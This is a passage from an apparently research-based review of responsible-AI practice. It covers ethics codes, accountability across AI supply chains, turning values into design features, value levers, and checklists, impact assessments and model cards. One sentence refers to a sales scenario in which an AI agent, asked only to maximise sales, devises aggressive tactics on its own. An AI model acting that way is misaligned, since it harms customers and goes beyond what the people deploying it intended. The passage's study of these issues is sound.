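Roberts and Zarrin therefore recommend that organisations bring all three approaches into their decisions. This is sensible, but they interviewed people individually and did not compare the decisions of mixed and uniform teams. Their finding that most participants relied on one dominant framework is also tentative. People may try to sound consistent in a single half-hour interview. The categories also overlap, since customer-centric reasoning includes legality and design-centric reasoning includes compliance. They quote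 one engineering manager as an example of design-centric reasoning but elsewhere say the same person remained customer-focused. No second researcher independently checked the coding, and 11 participants are too few to show whether engineers reason differently from product managers.

The prominence of business and legal reasoning is better supported, because earlier interviews found something similar. According to *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers typically thought about responsibility in terms of finance, customer relations and legislation. They thought of harm mainly as physical, which would make an unfair loan refusal easy to overlook. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, so distance from the people affected may influence how practitioners approach responsibility.

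### An experiment with the ACM code

Professional bodies publish codes of ethics partly to guide decisions like these. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading one changes what developers say they would do. They gave 11 short invented cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Most came from programmers' questions on an online forum or from an earlier study of business students. One resembled the dispute over an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo, and another resembled Volkswagen's use of software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure.

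Every participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly assigned group of 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with access to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the backbone was strong ethical standards.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. The result was the same after the researchers excluded two students who had spent little time on the page and had not opened the full code.

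The code could do little to improve responses to some vignettes. In the Waymo case, 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay late at work instead of taking data home. But based on the published counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write the test-evading software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code.

The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a modest one. Each group had about 50 professionals, so by a rough calculation the researchers had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. On the vignette about collecting user data, 59% of professionals who saw the code and 46% of the others chose the same option. That 13-point gap may be due to chance, but a real gap of that size would matter to a company.

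Both groups also heard that their company had high standards, so the study compared a specific code with a general statement about ethics. Participants read the code without training, discussion or any penalty for ignoring it. Mittelstadt cited this study of the ACM code, but it measured only what participants said they would do in invented cases. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that studies in other fields have sometimes found fewer unethical choices when people have a code.

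Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair would write the test-evading software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ from the others in ways that explain the result. Still, the result fits the experiment in which concrete stories of harm got practitioners to think harder about their own systems.

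### Conflicting principles in Swedish public organisations

A practitioner who takes a code of ethics seriously may still find that it permits several answers. Figueras, Verhagen and Cerratto Pargman (2022), in *Exploring tensions in Responsible AI in practice*, interviewed practitioners working in or for Swedish public organisations about how they interpret and apply ethical principles. The researchers found tensions in how practitioners interpreted the principles in their own work, and tensions of ethos, meaning the character and outlook of a person or organisation. They argue that understanding ethics in practice requires studying such tensions and how people deal with them.

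Suppose a public agency uses AI to select benefit claims for closer checks. Transparency is a reason to tell claimants exactly why the system picked them, but detailed explanations may help dishonest claimants avoid the checks. One official could defend publishing the criteria and another could defend withholding them, each citing a principle the agency has adopted. Neither official is necessarily less ethical than the other. The interviews come from one country, but they suggest that principles are hard to apply for reasons besides the pursuit of profit.

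### Where practitioners place responsibility

When values conflict, it matters who makes the final decision. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work. They knew about prominent failures, such as racial bias in software used for parole decisions, but were much less clear about who was responsible.

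Many practitioners began with the law. One participant said that an organisation's first priority was whether its use of data was legal, while ethics was "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Others relied on their employer. One praised the company they worked for as highly ethical but could not remember what its motto stood for. Practitioners also deferred to clients, among whom Orr and Davis include paying customers, senior executives and the funders of academic research. One said that the team would give advice and refuse illegal work, but "ultimately, it's up to the client."

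Clients can set goals but often lack the knowledge to supervise how practitioners meet them. One participant said accountability never came up in discussions with clients because they didn't understand the algorithms well enough to ask. Practitioners therefore make many consequential choices alone, sometimes in a hurry. Another participant did not want to spend a week on an improvement when only an afternoon was available. Practitioners accepted some responsibility for these technical choices, but once a product was in use, they held its users partly responsible, as well as the AI system itself, because the system could change in ways they had not foreseen.

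This arrangement can leave no one responsible for a serious decision. An executive asks for more profit or more clicks and assumes the experts will deal with any problems. The data scientist then treats that goal as the ethical framework for the job. One participant gave the example of advertisements that ended up on a neo-Nazi site because it produced excellent numbers, although nobody had wanted to support the site.

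Practitioners who say a client or a law is responsible are not necessarily making excuses, since clients can overrule them. The interviews show how practitioners think about responsibility, but they can't establish who deserves the blame when a project causes harm.

### Responsibility in modular work

Most programmers build software from modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Modules let a programmer repair one part without studying the others. A company might take a freely available vision model, adapt it for security cameras and sell it to an installer, who sets it up at a power plant.

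Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain was responsible for dealing with it.

They gave this answer whether they worked far from the final user or close to it. One participant who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who sells machines for making pipe. If a buyer uses the pipe for gun barrels, he said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client that launched the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients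 worked much closer to the final use. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

The division of labour also affected who filled in ethics assessments. A user experience researcher said this was not his role. Engineers usually did it, although he talked to customers and they might not. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. One engineer had no time in his week for responsible AI because nobody had told him to worry about it. If the person who completes an ethics assessment knows little about the product's users, the organisation may be treating responsibility as paperwork.

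All but one of the 27 participants were men, and the researchers recruited some of them through existing contacts. Even so, the agreement with Orr and Davis is notable, because the researchers interviewed different people and heard much the same reasoning, including comparisons with arms manufacturing. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists four common barriers to responsible AI: modularity and the supply chain metaphor, the belief that tools are neutral, limited power to act, and organisational culture.

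Widder and Nafus propose three remedies, which differ in how much of modular work they would keep:

- **Working within modules:** Managers define who is responsible for each part of the ethics work. Each team adds what it knows about the model's flaws and uses to a document that travels with the model. This is the easiest change to make, but it gives no voice to people outside the chain.
- **Strengthening the connections:** Suppliers accept obligations in their contracts, and customers ask how the supplier obtained consent for its data or paid the people who labelled it. Small customers may lack the influence to get answers.
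- **Rejecting modularity:** Developers build for particular people and work closely with them. In one healthcare project, a team held weekly meetings with community health workers for 19 months to design a patient intake form. Such work is slow, and the result may be of little use elsewhere.

The interviews explain why these remedies might help, but Widder and Nafus did not test any of them.

### Limited sight along the supply chain

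A practitioner who accepts responsibility for harm elsewhere in the supply chain may still be unable to see that harm. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of an organisation's view its accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the organisations they deal with, but often nothing beyond that.

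Suppose the bank pays a vendor to extract applicants' incomes from payslips, and the vendor's service relies on a language model from a larger company. The model often misreads a payslip format that is common among part-time workers. The bank sees only low incomes for these applicants. The vendor knows that the model makes mistakes but not that they lead to refused loans. The larger company may not know that the bank is using its model.

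To assess this risk, someone must know both how the model was built and how the bank uses it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many supply chains nobody has enough knowledge of both, or enough control over them. They consider this a serious problem for laws and company policies that rely on risk assessments. A popular service can also spread problems widely, because every product that uses a biased model may inherit the bias.

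Legal responsibility may not match actual control. Under European data protection law, a controller has the main responsibility for personal data, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. The customer of an AI service will probably count as the controller and the provider as a processor. But the customer may be a small company that has no AI expertise and accepted the provider's standard contract, while the provider built the model and can change or withdraw it at will.

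Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the proposed EU AI Act. They feared that a customer who used a general AI service for a new purpose would become responsible for training and testing that the customer could not influence. The adopted Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including a duty to give information to companies that build on them, so the criticism applies less to the law than to the proposal.

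Their paper is a conceptual argument without interviews or measurements. It convincingly explains how everyone may miss a problem, but not how often this happens. The concern recurs in later work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes gaps between organisations in its account of the conditions that make accountability for AI impossible.

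A provider could partly remedy this by asking customers what they intend to do before giving them access, much as banks must identify their clients, and by monitoring for misuse. Cobbe and colleagues note that these measures would let a provider see only a step or two further.

### Whether the user of a tool bears the responsibility

The comparisons with guns and OneNote express a common belief that responsibility lies with whoever uses a tool. Here the user is the person or organisation that deploys the tool, such as the bank, not the applicant who is refused a loan.

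There are good reasons to hold users responsible. They choose the purpose and know their own circumstances better, while the maker of a general tool can't anticipate every use. One product manager told Roberts and Zarrin that customers were often "just closer to the decision-making process". A supplier that blocks lawful uses on moral grounds imposes its own values on customers, and the survey by Jakesch and colleagues shows that reasonable people weigh fairness and performance differently. If users could shift the blame to suppliers, they would also have less reason to check what they buy. A bank, for example, should not be able to answer a complaint about a refused loan by blaming its software.

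But these reasons don't show that the maker has no responsibility. OneNote contributes nothing to a robbery plan, whereas the developers of a loan model choose the data and the target that influence who gets a loan. The comparison is even weaker for an agent. In the sales scenario, the company asked only for as many sales as possible, and the agent came up with the aggressive tactics.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may also lack the knowledge they would need. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. A risk may also arise only when several companies' components work together, in which case no supplier could have found it by testing its own part.

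Makers often have more influence than they admit. One participant in the study by Widder and Nafus described how his team removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Others could still build the missing parts, so the team had not prevented misuse, but it had made misuse harder. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers use their contracts to control how customers use a service while disclaiming legal accountability for the results. Because providers can forbid particular uses, they have difficulty arguing that they have no influence over how their services are used.

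Holding the user of an AI system responsible need not reduce the maker's responsibility, though much of the disagreement comes from assuming that it must. If the vendor hides a known error and the bank never checks the extracted incomes, each is fully to blame for its own failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the organisation using the AI should remain primarily responsible, while developers and others are responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

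This is more convincing than holding the user responsible for everything, although the criteria can conflict. The company that built the language model has the most control over its errors but knows the least about the bank's applicants. The same reasoning applies to individuals. An engineer at the vendor who discovers the payslip error should report it, but may have no authority to delay a release and may fear retaliation for objecting.

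Shared responsibility can also lead everyone to wait for someone else to act. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that people who answer only for the components they directly control may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. A team could guard against this by writing down, for each known risk, who can detect the harm and who can fix it. For the payslip error, the bank could compare a sample of extracted incomes with the original documents, and the vendor could correct the extraction or switch to another model. No one is really responsible for a risk if the team can't name anyone for it, or if the person it names doesn't know about the role.

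## Turning a value into a feature of the system

A value that a team agrees on affects the product only if the team acts on it. The team can turn the value into a requirement it can test, a limit on the data it collects, a feature, or a rule about how people use the system.

A non-profit organisation went through this process with a chatbot for people who may be victims of human trafficking. The word "privacy" was too general to guide the design, so staff designed for the particular danger of an abuser looking over the user's shoulder. This suggests that anyone else who sees or picks up the phone should learn as little as possible. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, who interviewed the programme's lead, describe the resulting safeguards. The chatbot has no user accounts and does not collect IP addresses, which can help to identify someone's internet connection. A quick-exit button lets the user leave at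 once, and the session resets after two hours of inactivity. The organisation's contracts also limit how long outside companies may keep data.

These protections make the chatbot less helpful in some ways. Without accounts, it can less easily tailor advice to returning users or resume their last conversation. The staff accepted this because stored information could expose users to harm.

### Four moments in anti-trafficking work

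The chatbot is one of the systems in a study by Do-Ngoc and Carmel, who interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026. The participants build, study or govern AI used against trafficking, and work in policing, commercial software, research and support for survivors. Most earlier studies looked at technology companies, where the pursuit of profit is an obvious reason to neglect a value. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field in which people broadly share a social purpose, to ask why they still build very different systems.

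They describe four moments at which a concern can survive or disappear. They call the last two "situated action" and "socio-technical materialisation".

| Moment | What has to happen | How the concern is lost | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Somebody recognises the problem | Nobody sees it or can put it into words | An investigator had nothing to add when asked about racial profiling |
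| Judgement | People decide how much it matters | Another aim outweighs it, and nobody has to justify the choice | A supply-chain specialist said that revenue had to come first |
| Action | Somebody does something about it | People lack time, money or authority, or leave the problem to users or the courts | A researcher could not afford to work with a tool's intended users |
| Materialisation | The decision takes a lasting form in software, data or routines | The team builds a narrower version, never releases it or stops maintaining it | Some tools lapsed after staff left |

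The moments do not follow a strict order. A researcher who helped build a screening tool for workers found that meeting real users could quickly change the team's direction, so action also led to new perceptions.

The scheme is useful because each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Training may help an investigator who has never considered profiling, but it will not help the researcher who already knew what to do and lacked the resources to do it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend involving affected communities in defining the problem, recording who made each trade-off and why, giving staff the authority and resources to act, and tracing what happened to each concern after the team built the system.

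### How privacy led to opposite designs

A private-sector developer of investigative software took almost the opposite approach to the chatbot's staff. The developer combined internet traffic records, advertising data, public information and closed sources to find signs of exploitation, and understood privacy as protecting the data already held, as data protection law requires. The developer thought people had no right to privacy where exploitation was taking place, and was prepared to use the data "regardless of any repercussions".

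The two systems' different purposes explain part of the contrast. The chatbot serves people who have chosen to contact it, while an investigator looks for victims who may be unable to ask for help. An investigator who kept as little data as the chatbot would probably find very few of them. The developer was also thinking of child trafficking, where failing to find a victim is a terrible outcome.

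Investigators do not know who is being exploited when they collect the data, which weakens the developer's argument. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research finding that supposed signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also occur in consensual sex work. Proposed signs of labour trafficking likewise appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A system that gathers everything will therefore collect data on many people who are neither victims nor traffickers, and the argument does not justify overriding their privacy.

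People who work with the police can take a different position from the developer's. A researcher who built tools for police and border agencies accepted the benefits of linking personal data but considered identifying individuals far more dangerous. The researcher thought human rights "completely justified" the resulting limits on investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that experience in both universities and law enforcement helped the researcher notice problems that others missed.

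The investigative developer took some responsible AI measures, including spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. These are useful for checking whether the results are reliable, but they don't address whether the developer should have collected the data at all. The finished system therefore reflected a narrower version of the privacy concern, and an outsider who saw only the audits could easily assume that privacy had been fully addressed.

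### Features that a team decides not to build

A team can sometimes respect a value by leaving something out. The team behind the workers' screening tool considered collecting photographs to help tell apart workers with similar names, and frontline staff supported the idea. After weighing this benefit against the danger to workers, the team decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm". It also restricted access to voice recordings and had the tool ask workers whether they wanted help to leave their situation, rather than letting the software decide.

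A finished product does not show why a feature is missing. Do-Ngoc and Carmel warn that an assessment can overlook what a team deliberately chose not to collect, and they recommend keeping a record of rejected alternatives. This is a risk for this tool because a partner organisation later took responsibility for it and the team adapted it for other countries. A newcomer could add photographs to solve the problem of similar names without knowing that the original team had considered and rejected them.

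The team had time to do fieldwork and revise its design, which the researcher called a "luxury" of working at a research institute. Another researcher, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, believed that responsible development required joining the community or organisation that would use the tool. But the fellowship that paid for the project did not provide the money, contacts or mandate to do so. This researcher lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished.

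People can also deal with most of a concern and postpone the rest. A researcher at an international organisation wanted to share data about victims who had received help, without identifying them. The researcher used synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of real ones, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. The researcher admitted that somebody might eventually be able to reverse the process, and planned to deal with that if it happened. That may be a reasonable risk, but nobody can recall the data once they are public, so waiting could harm the people in the records.

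The study shows how people with similar commitments arrive at different designs, but not how often this happens. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recruited 11 of the 14 participants through professional contacts and referrals. They relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the systems in use, so it is unknown whether the chatbot's exit button has protected anyone. They also did not interview any survivors or workers.

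### How scientists matched principles to their existing practice

Values may also become narrower when people fit them to work they already do. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in early 2021 with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers gave participants the Australian Government's eight voluntary principles for AI and asked them to discuss the three or four most relevant to their work. Participants often pointed to habits from science or engineering.

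| Principle | What participants did or proposed | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Let other scientists reproduce results, publish code | Telling affected people that AI played a part in a decision |
| Privacy | Get approval from a research ethics committee, avoid personal data | Privacy risks in projects that do not count as research on humans |
| Accountability | Test the system, keep logs, publish reproducible papers | Agreeing who answers for a harmful decision |
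| Contestability (being able to challenge a result) | Let a doctor or other user overrule the system | A way for the patient to object |
| Well-being | Work on projects with a social or environmental benefit | Checking whether the benefit occurred |

Existing practice can support an ethical value even when people adopted it for another reason. In one genomics project, the team split the analysis across many machines, mainly for speed. This also protected privacy, because institutions could collaborate without handing over their data. Teams cannot rely on existing practice to have such benefits, however. Participants regarded publishing code as a form of transparency, but they said it often did not happen because it takes time and may reduce the code's commercial value.

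The match was poorest for values with no established scientific routine. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, while human-centred values, such as respect for human rights and autonomy, came up in three, partly because participants were asked to choose only a few principles. Participants discussed human-centred values mainly when describing projects created with Indigenous communities, who expected a say in where their data would be stored and wanted to benefit from the process as well as the result. The principle seems to have become concrete when people outside the agency could say what it meant to them.

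In *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) used the same interviews to examine how the principles were handled during development. Well-being often remained an indirect aim that nobody could verify. One participant felt good about using machine learning to forecast the yield of a grass species, because such work could help the environment. To turn that benefit into a requirement, the team would have to specify it and measure it, for example by checking whether farmers who used the forecasts applied less fertiliser.

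Teams also tended to assess ethical risks once and then forget about them, although a system that keeps learning from new data may develop new risks. When principles conflicted, teams often chose one over the other and rarely brought the people concerned together to look for a balance. Some of these choices were still thoughtful. One team picked a slightly less accurate medical model because they could explain its predictions to doctors.

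Rules about how a system should be used were especially easy to ignore. One scientist built a system that based its recommendations on criteria agreed with the client, but the client then used other criteria to make decisions. Another said that developers can attach warnings about a dataset's limits but have little control over whether anyone respects them. When a team has a choice, it should therefore prefer protections that work without the user's cooperation. If the chatbot never collects addresses, it cannot leak them, and the team does not have to rely on everyone with access to follow a rule against misusing them.

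All the participants worked for one public research agency, and scientists who publish papers are more likely than commercial engineers to think of transparency as reproducibility. Engineers elsewhere probably put principles into practice differently.

### Is "gap" the right word?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants discovered what privacy or safety required while choosing data, categories and features, and what they learned changed how they understood the principle. The authors therefore object to the idea of a principles-to-practice gap, which suggests that an organisation first settles its principles and then applies them. Calling the result a gap, they argue, treats it as a failure of implementation, awareness or compliance, when much of it comes from the institutions and professions in which people learn what counts as a problem.

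Other fieldwork supports this objection. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, studied three start-ups that were revising their principles and their practices. They found that the start-ups developed the two together, moved back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed. This conflicts with the metaphor of a gap that needs a bridge, which implies that principles and practice are separate, that work moves from one to the other, and that neither changes.

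In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes long fieldwork with a Finnish start-up that helped Helsinki and Amsterdam create public registers of their AI systems. The start-up began with several principles and looked for one it could act on. It settled on transparency, which it thought would make the others possible, and then had to decide what a transparent city would do. After consulting developers, city governments and members of the public, it chose a website on which developers disclose facts such as a system's possible risks. Transparency thereby came to mean that organisations report on themselves, whereas an older, stricter meaning involved opening records to outside watchdogs. This change did not require anyone to act in bad faith. Moats attributes it partly to limits on what anyone could force companies to disclose, and partly to the need to keep the support of all the interested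 parties.

The objection is right about how principles acquire meaning, but the older description still explains a good deal. "Gap" is a fair word for the situation of the researcher with the unfinished maritime tool, who had a clear idea of what to do but could not do it. Psychologists use a similar idea for individuals. According to Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, a gap between values and action may appear when people adopt a value under outside pressure, feel they have little control, or hold conflicting values. In *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) also found a discernible gap at the BBC, based on 22 interviews about transparency and explainability.

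Commercial incentives are another reason to keep the older description. Schiff and colleagues listed them among the causes of the gap, and a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports their warning that companies may take up AI ethics to improve their standing with customers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose to study a field where incentives were a less obvious explanation, so their findings cannot show that incentives matter less elsewhere. A private-sector supply-chain specialist in their study said that most companies did not care about exploitation and acted under pressure from investors.

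The word also helps hold organisations to the original promise. If an organisation may freely redefine a principle in practice, it can reduce transparency to whatever it already publishes and report success. Moats accepts that some narrowing is inevitable but suggests asking how easily people can reverse it and whether complaints from outsiders can change it. A city that added independent inspections to its register after residents complained would pass this test. The idea of a gap is most useful for showing that a product falls short of a promise, while the four moments are more useful for finding where that happened.

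### Value levers

A concern is easier to build into a system if the team discusses it before the design is fixed. Information scientist Katie Shilton named the activities that start such discussions "values levers". *Finding Values Levers* defines them as practices that open new conversations about social values and encourage agreement on those values "as design criteria". The agreement matters because discussing a value does not by itself change the design.

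The idea came from two years of observation at a university laboratory in Los Angeles, which Shilton (2011) describes in *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*. The laboratory made software that used mobile phones to collect data about people's movements and habits. Its members talked about privacy, but they built the features that collect data much sooner than those that limit or delete it. When students called a prototype "functional", they meant that it could capture personal data, whether or not it could protect that data. One project had a plan to keep raw data for only six months at a time. With staff leaving and a technology exhibition approaching, a senior member suggested discussing the plan later, and the team never carried it out.

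Several ordinary activities worked against this habit:

- **Testing the software on themselves.** A graduate student showed colleagues a map of her own recent journeys, which revealed that she cut through car parks and petrol stations to avoid traffic. She took it off the screen at once, and they teased her for weeks. She later became the lead developer of the laboratory's privacy software and traced some of her interest to experiences like this.
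- **Working with other disciplines.** Computer scientists concentrated on the system that carried the data. Statisticians kept asking what the data meant and whether a pattern was just noise, which also led to discussions about how to present and share personal information.
- **Treating a value as a technical puzzle.** Students found privacy dull when they thought of it as security rules. It became more attractive as the question of how to give users control over their own data. This led to the Personal Data Vault, a store in which users could examine their data before deciding what to share.
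- **Asking users.** People with HIV told designers that their willingness to record sexual behaviour depended on who would see it and why. One would answer questions before sex but not afterwards.

User feedback could also weaken a value. A designer who tested other software, mostly on students, concluded that people "just don't care" about location tracking. But students who already share their location online are a poor guide to how someone with an abusive partner would feel about being tracked. A team that asks only the people who are easiest to reach may use their answers to justify dropping a protection that others need.

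Even a successful lever did not always lead to a finished feature. One graduate student did most of the technical work on the Personal Data Vault, and the team behind a health application connected its first prototype to the database without using the vault. Shilton worked in the laboratory as an advocate for values and may have prompted some of the discussions she recorded. The projects took place in a university laboratory and predate current AI, but the link between handling one's own data and caring about privacy is plausible well beyond that setting.

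### Tensions between roles, and ten levers

People on commercial AI teams want different things from the same value. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff, at 10 organisations between April and June 2022. A recruitment agency advertised the study and spoke to volunteers by phone, and the researchers then chose people in varied roles who had experience of responsible AI work.

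Some of the tensions were about what a value means. A user experience researcher working on a product with a large language model wanted explanations detailed enough to reveal problems in the model's behaviour, while users wanted something simple. Another, in finance, helped add many explanations for transparency, then learned that they made people trust the feature too much. A senior data scientist's colleagues were split about evenly over whether one set of values could apply to every product or each project needed its own.

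Timing also caused trouble. Some practitioners saw a value as something to introduce in stages, but users saw it as a right they should have from the start. If someone raised fairness late in a project, engineers might have to go back to the data and rebuild the model. Still, one engineer saw late objections as a chance to improve the product before it was released and harmed anyone.

Familiar values had an advantage in these disputes. Eighteen of the 23 practitioners were comfortable discussing privacy and security, for which their organisations often had established teams and procedures. Some gave less attention to values, such as avoiding harm, that had no agreed measure. Teams could prioritise accuracy simply because it was easier and cheaper to work on. A team may therefore leave out a value without deciding that it is unimportant.

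Varanasi and Goyal describe ten levers that practitioners used against these problems. One user experience researcher asked colleagues to argue for values from the perspective of another role, which made them defend values that their own jobs rarely required them to consider. An engineer, for example, might have to speak for a user whom the product excludes. The team collected as many values as it could, let people disagree, and then chose a small set to build. Diversity and inclusion caused the most disagreement.

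The staff of a responsible AI programme used a related trick. They took an objection that the team needed to hear and wrote it in the voice of one of the team's members. The members then argued among themselves and were less likely to feel inspected by outsiders.

Practitioners also involved people from outside their teams. An engineer working on healthcare in India arranged visits to the communities that would use the system. The visits drew quieter colleagues into the discussion and introduced social justice as a concern. A data scientist at a start-up held a panel on what explainability meant to groups such as charities and government, so the team could see how many different explanations it might have to provide.

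Some organisations held office hours for teams that could not agree, usually 30 minutes with an expert and a facilitator. One facilitator helped a team that was arguing about explanations by describing a woman who has had a miscarriage and keeps seeing content about babies. An accurate explanation of why the system chose that content could make the experience worse. The team could then decide whether to show an explanation in that specific case, and that decision is much easier to turn into a design rule than "be transparent".

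Practitioners also used video clips of users to persuade colleagues. The researcher who ran the role-playing exercise chose painful or moving clips but checked that each was representative, since using an atypical story would be manipulative. Other methods included certification by outside specialists, reviews of research, safe spaces for open discussion, and standard documents such as model cards, which record how a team built a model and for whom.

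The interviews make these levers easy to copy but provide little evidence of how well they work. Varanasi and Goyal did not compare teams with and without the levers or check the finished products, and they acknowledge that practitioners found the levers largely by chance. The participants were also more committed to responsible AI than most of their colleagues would be, so a role-playing exercise may go differently with a less committed group.

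Levers are least likely to help when the person who disagrees is outside the team and has the final say. A team building a model to manage street lighting for a client wanted to give priority to areas with high crime, where a blackout would be most dangerous. The client replied that people in those areas would vandalise the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. The request went to the bottom of the list, and the team stopped pursuing it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues that individual workers often lack the power to decide, while those who have it often respond to financial incentives. It therefore proposes looking beyond design tools to organisational processes, communities of advocates, and law.

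## Choosing and using checklists, fairness metrics and impact assessments

Practitioners found many of their value levers by chance, and a team that relies on chance will sometimes miss a value. Checklists, templates and software can make the work more systematic. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, searched for such tools in late 2022 and found 145 that practitioners or other people could use directly. The main kinds differ in the help they give and the decisions they leave to the team.

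| Tool | What it provides | When it helps most | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Prompts for discussing possible harms | Every stage, if the team adapts it | The answers, including how large a difference between groups is acceptable |
| Model card or datasheet | A record of how a team built a model or dataset | During building and at handover | Often the early choices, such as why the team picked its target |
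| Impact assessment | A list of affected people, risks and remedies for one use | During design and again before launch | Whether anyone carries out the remedies |
| Fairness toolkit | Metrics that compare groups, and methods for reducing differences | Mostly testing | Which metric matters, and harms that are hard to count |
| Interpretability toolkit | Estimates of which inputs influenced a prediction | Testing and finding faults | Whether those influences are acceptable |
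| Harm-finding software | Suggestions of what could go wrong | Early prototyping | How likely each harm is |

### Checklists

Most AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a process for assessing risks. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) objected that this format makes difficult decisions look like simple compliance.

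Other fields offer reasons for caution about checklists. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped or combined items that seemed redundant. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. A pilot's checklist is also mainly a reminder of known steps, while an AI team may not know in advance what could go wrong. Structural engineering is a closer parallel, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks.

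Madaio and colleagues designed their checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews while drafting a first version, then ran 27 workshops in which participants suggested changes and marked the items their teams would find easy or difficult. The checklist has six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. In the envision stage, the team considers who might suffer harms such as stereotyping or unequal access. In the evolve stage, the team monitors the system and considers shutting it down if it fails the team's fairness criteria and nobody can fix it.

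The team has to set those criteria itself, because the checklist contains no numerical thresholds. One participant had warned that a list with targets "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair." Without thresholds, however, a team under pressure can choose criteria that its system already meets.

Participants expected the items on consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch to be especially difficult. After launch, their teams usually tracked revenue, speed or the number of users but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. The researchers kept these items, hoping they would push organisations to change.

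In the published version of *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues also warn that considering each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. Suppose a system selects 40 of 50 qualified people in each of four groups: women, men, younger people and older people. Every group has a selection rate of 80%, but the system may have selected all 25 younger women and only 15 of the 25 older women.

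### Adapting a checklist

The designers expected teams to adapt the checklist but did not specify how. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to fit the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Only four had used an AI ethics or fairness checklist before, so most were describing what they would do.

To adapt the list, somebody has to decide which items apply, add rules for the field (such as health privacy law), turn each item into a task and find a person to do it. One participant loved the item about who gains or loses power through the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Most participants thought product or project managers should adapt the list, with help from data scientists. But nobody was clearly responsible for the result, and participants were unsure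 who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly.

One participant wanted to add the checklist items to an existing privacy review because staff were tired of reviews. This would make the items harder to skip, but Madaio and colleagues warn that people may then treat fairness as only a part of privacy.

The extra work also helped one data science manager's team, which discussed its ethics checklist at the start of each project. When somebody later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer back to its agreement that it needed this data to measure unequal effects. A finished list from the company may therefore save teams time but remove some of the discussion that makes a checklist useful.

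### Model cards and impact assessments

A datasheet records how a dataset was made, and a model card does the same for a model. These documents help people who reuse the data or model, provided that the template suits the case. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that reused one dataset's template for another dataset that seemed similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the new data.

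The review by Deng and colleagues suggests that documentation has become more routine. Early studies describe it as piecemeal and barely connected to fairness or transparency, while in some recent ones it counts towards practitioners' performance targets. Teams still struggle to keep documents up to date when models change quickly. Several papers also recommend that documents cover early choices. For example, a model card for the bank's loan system could report error rates by sex in detail without explaining why the team chose missed payments as the outcome to predict.

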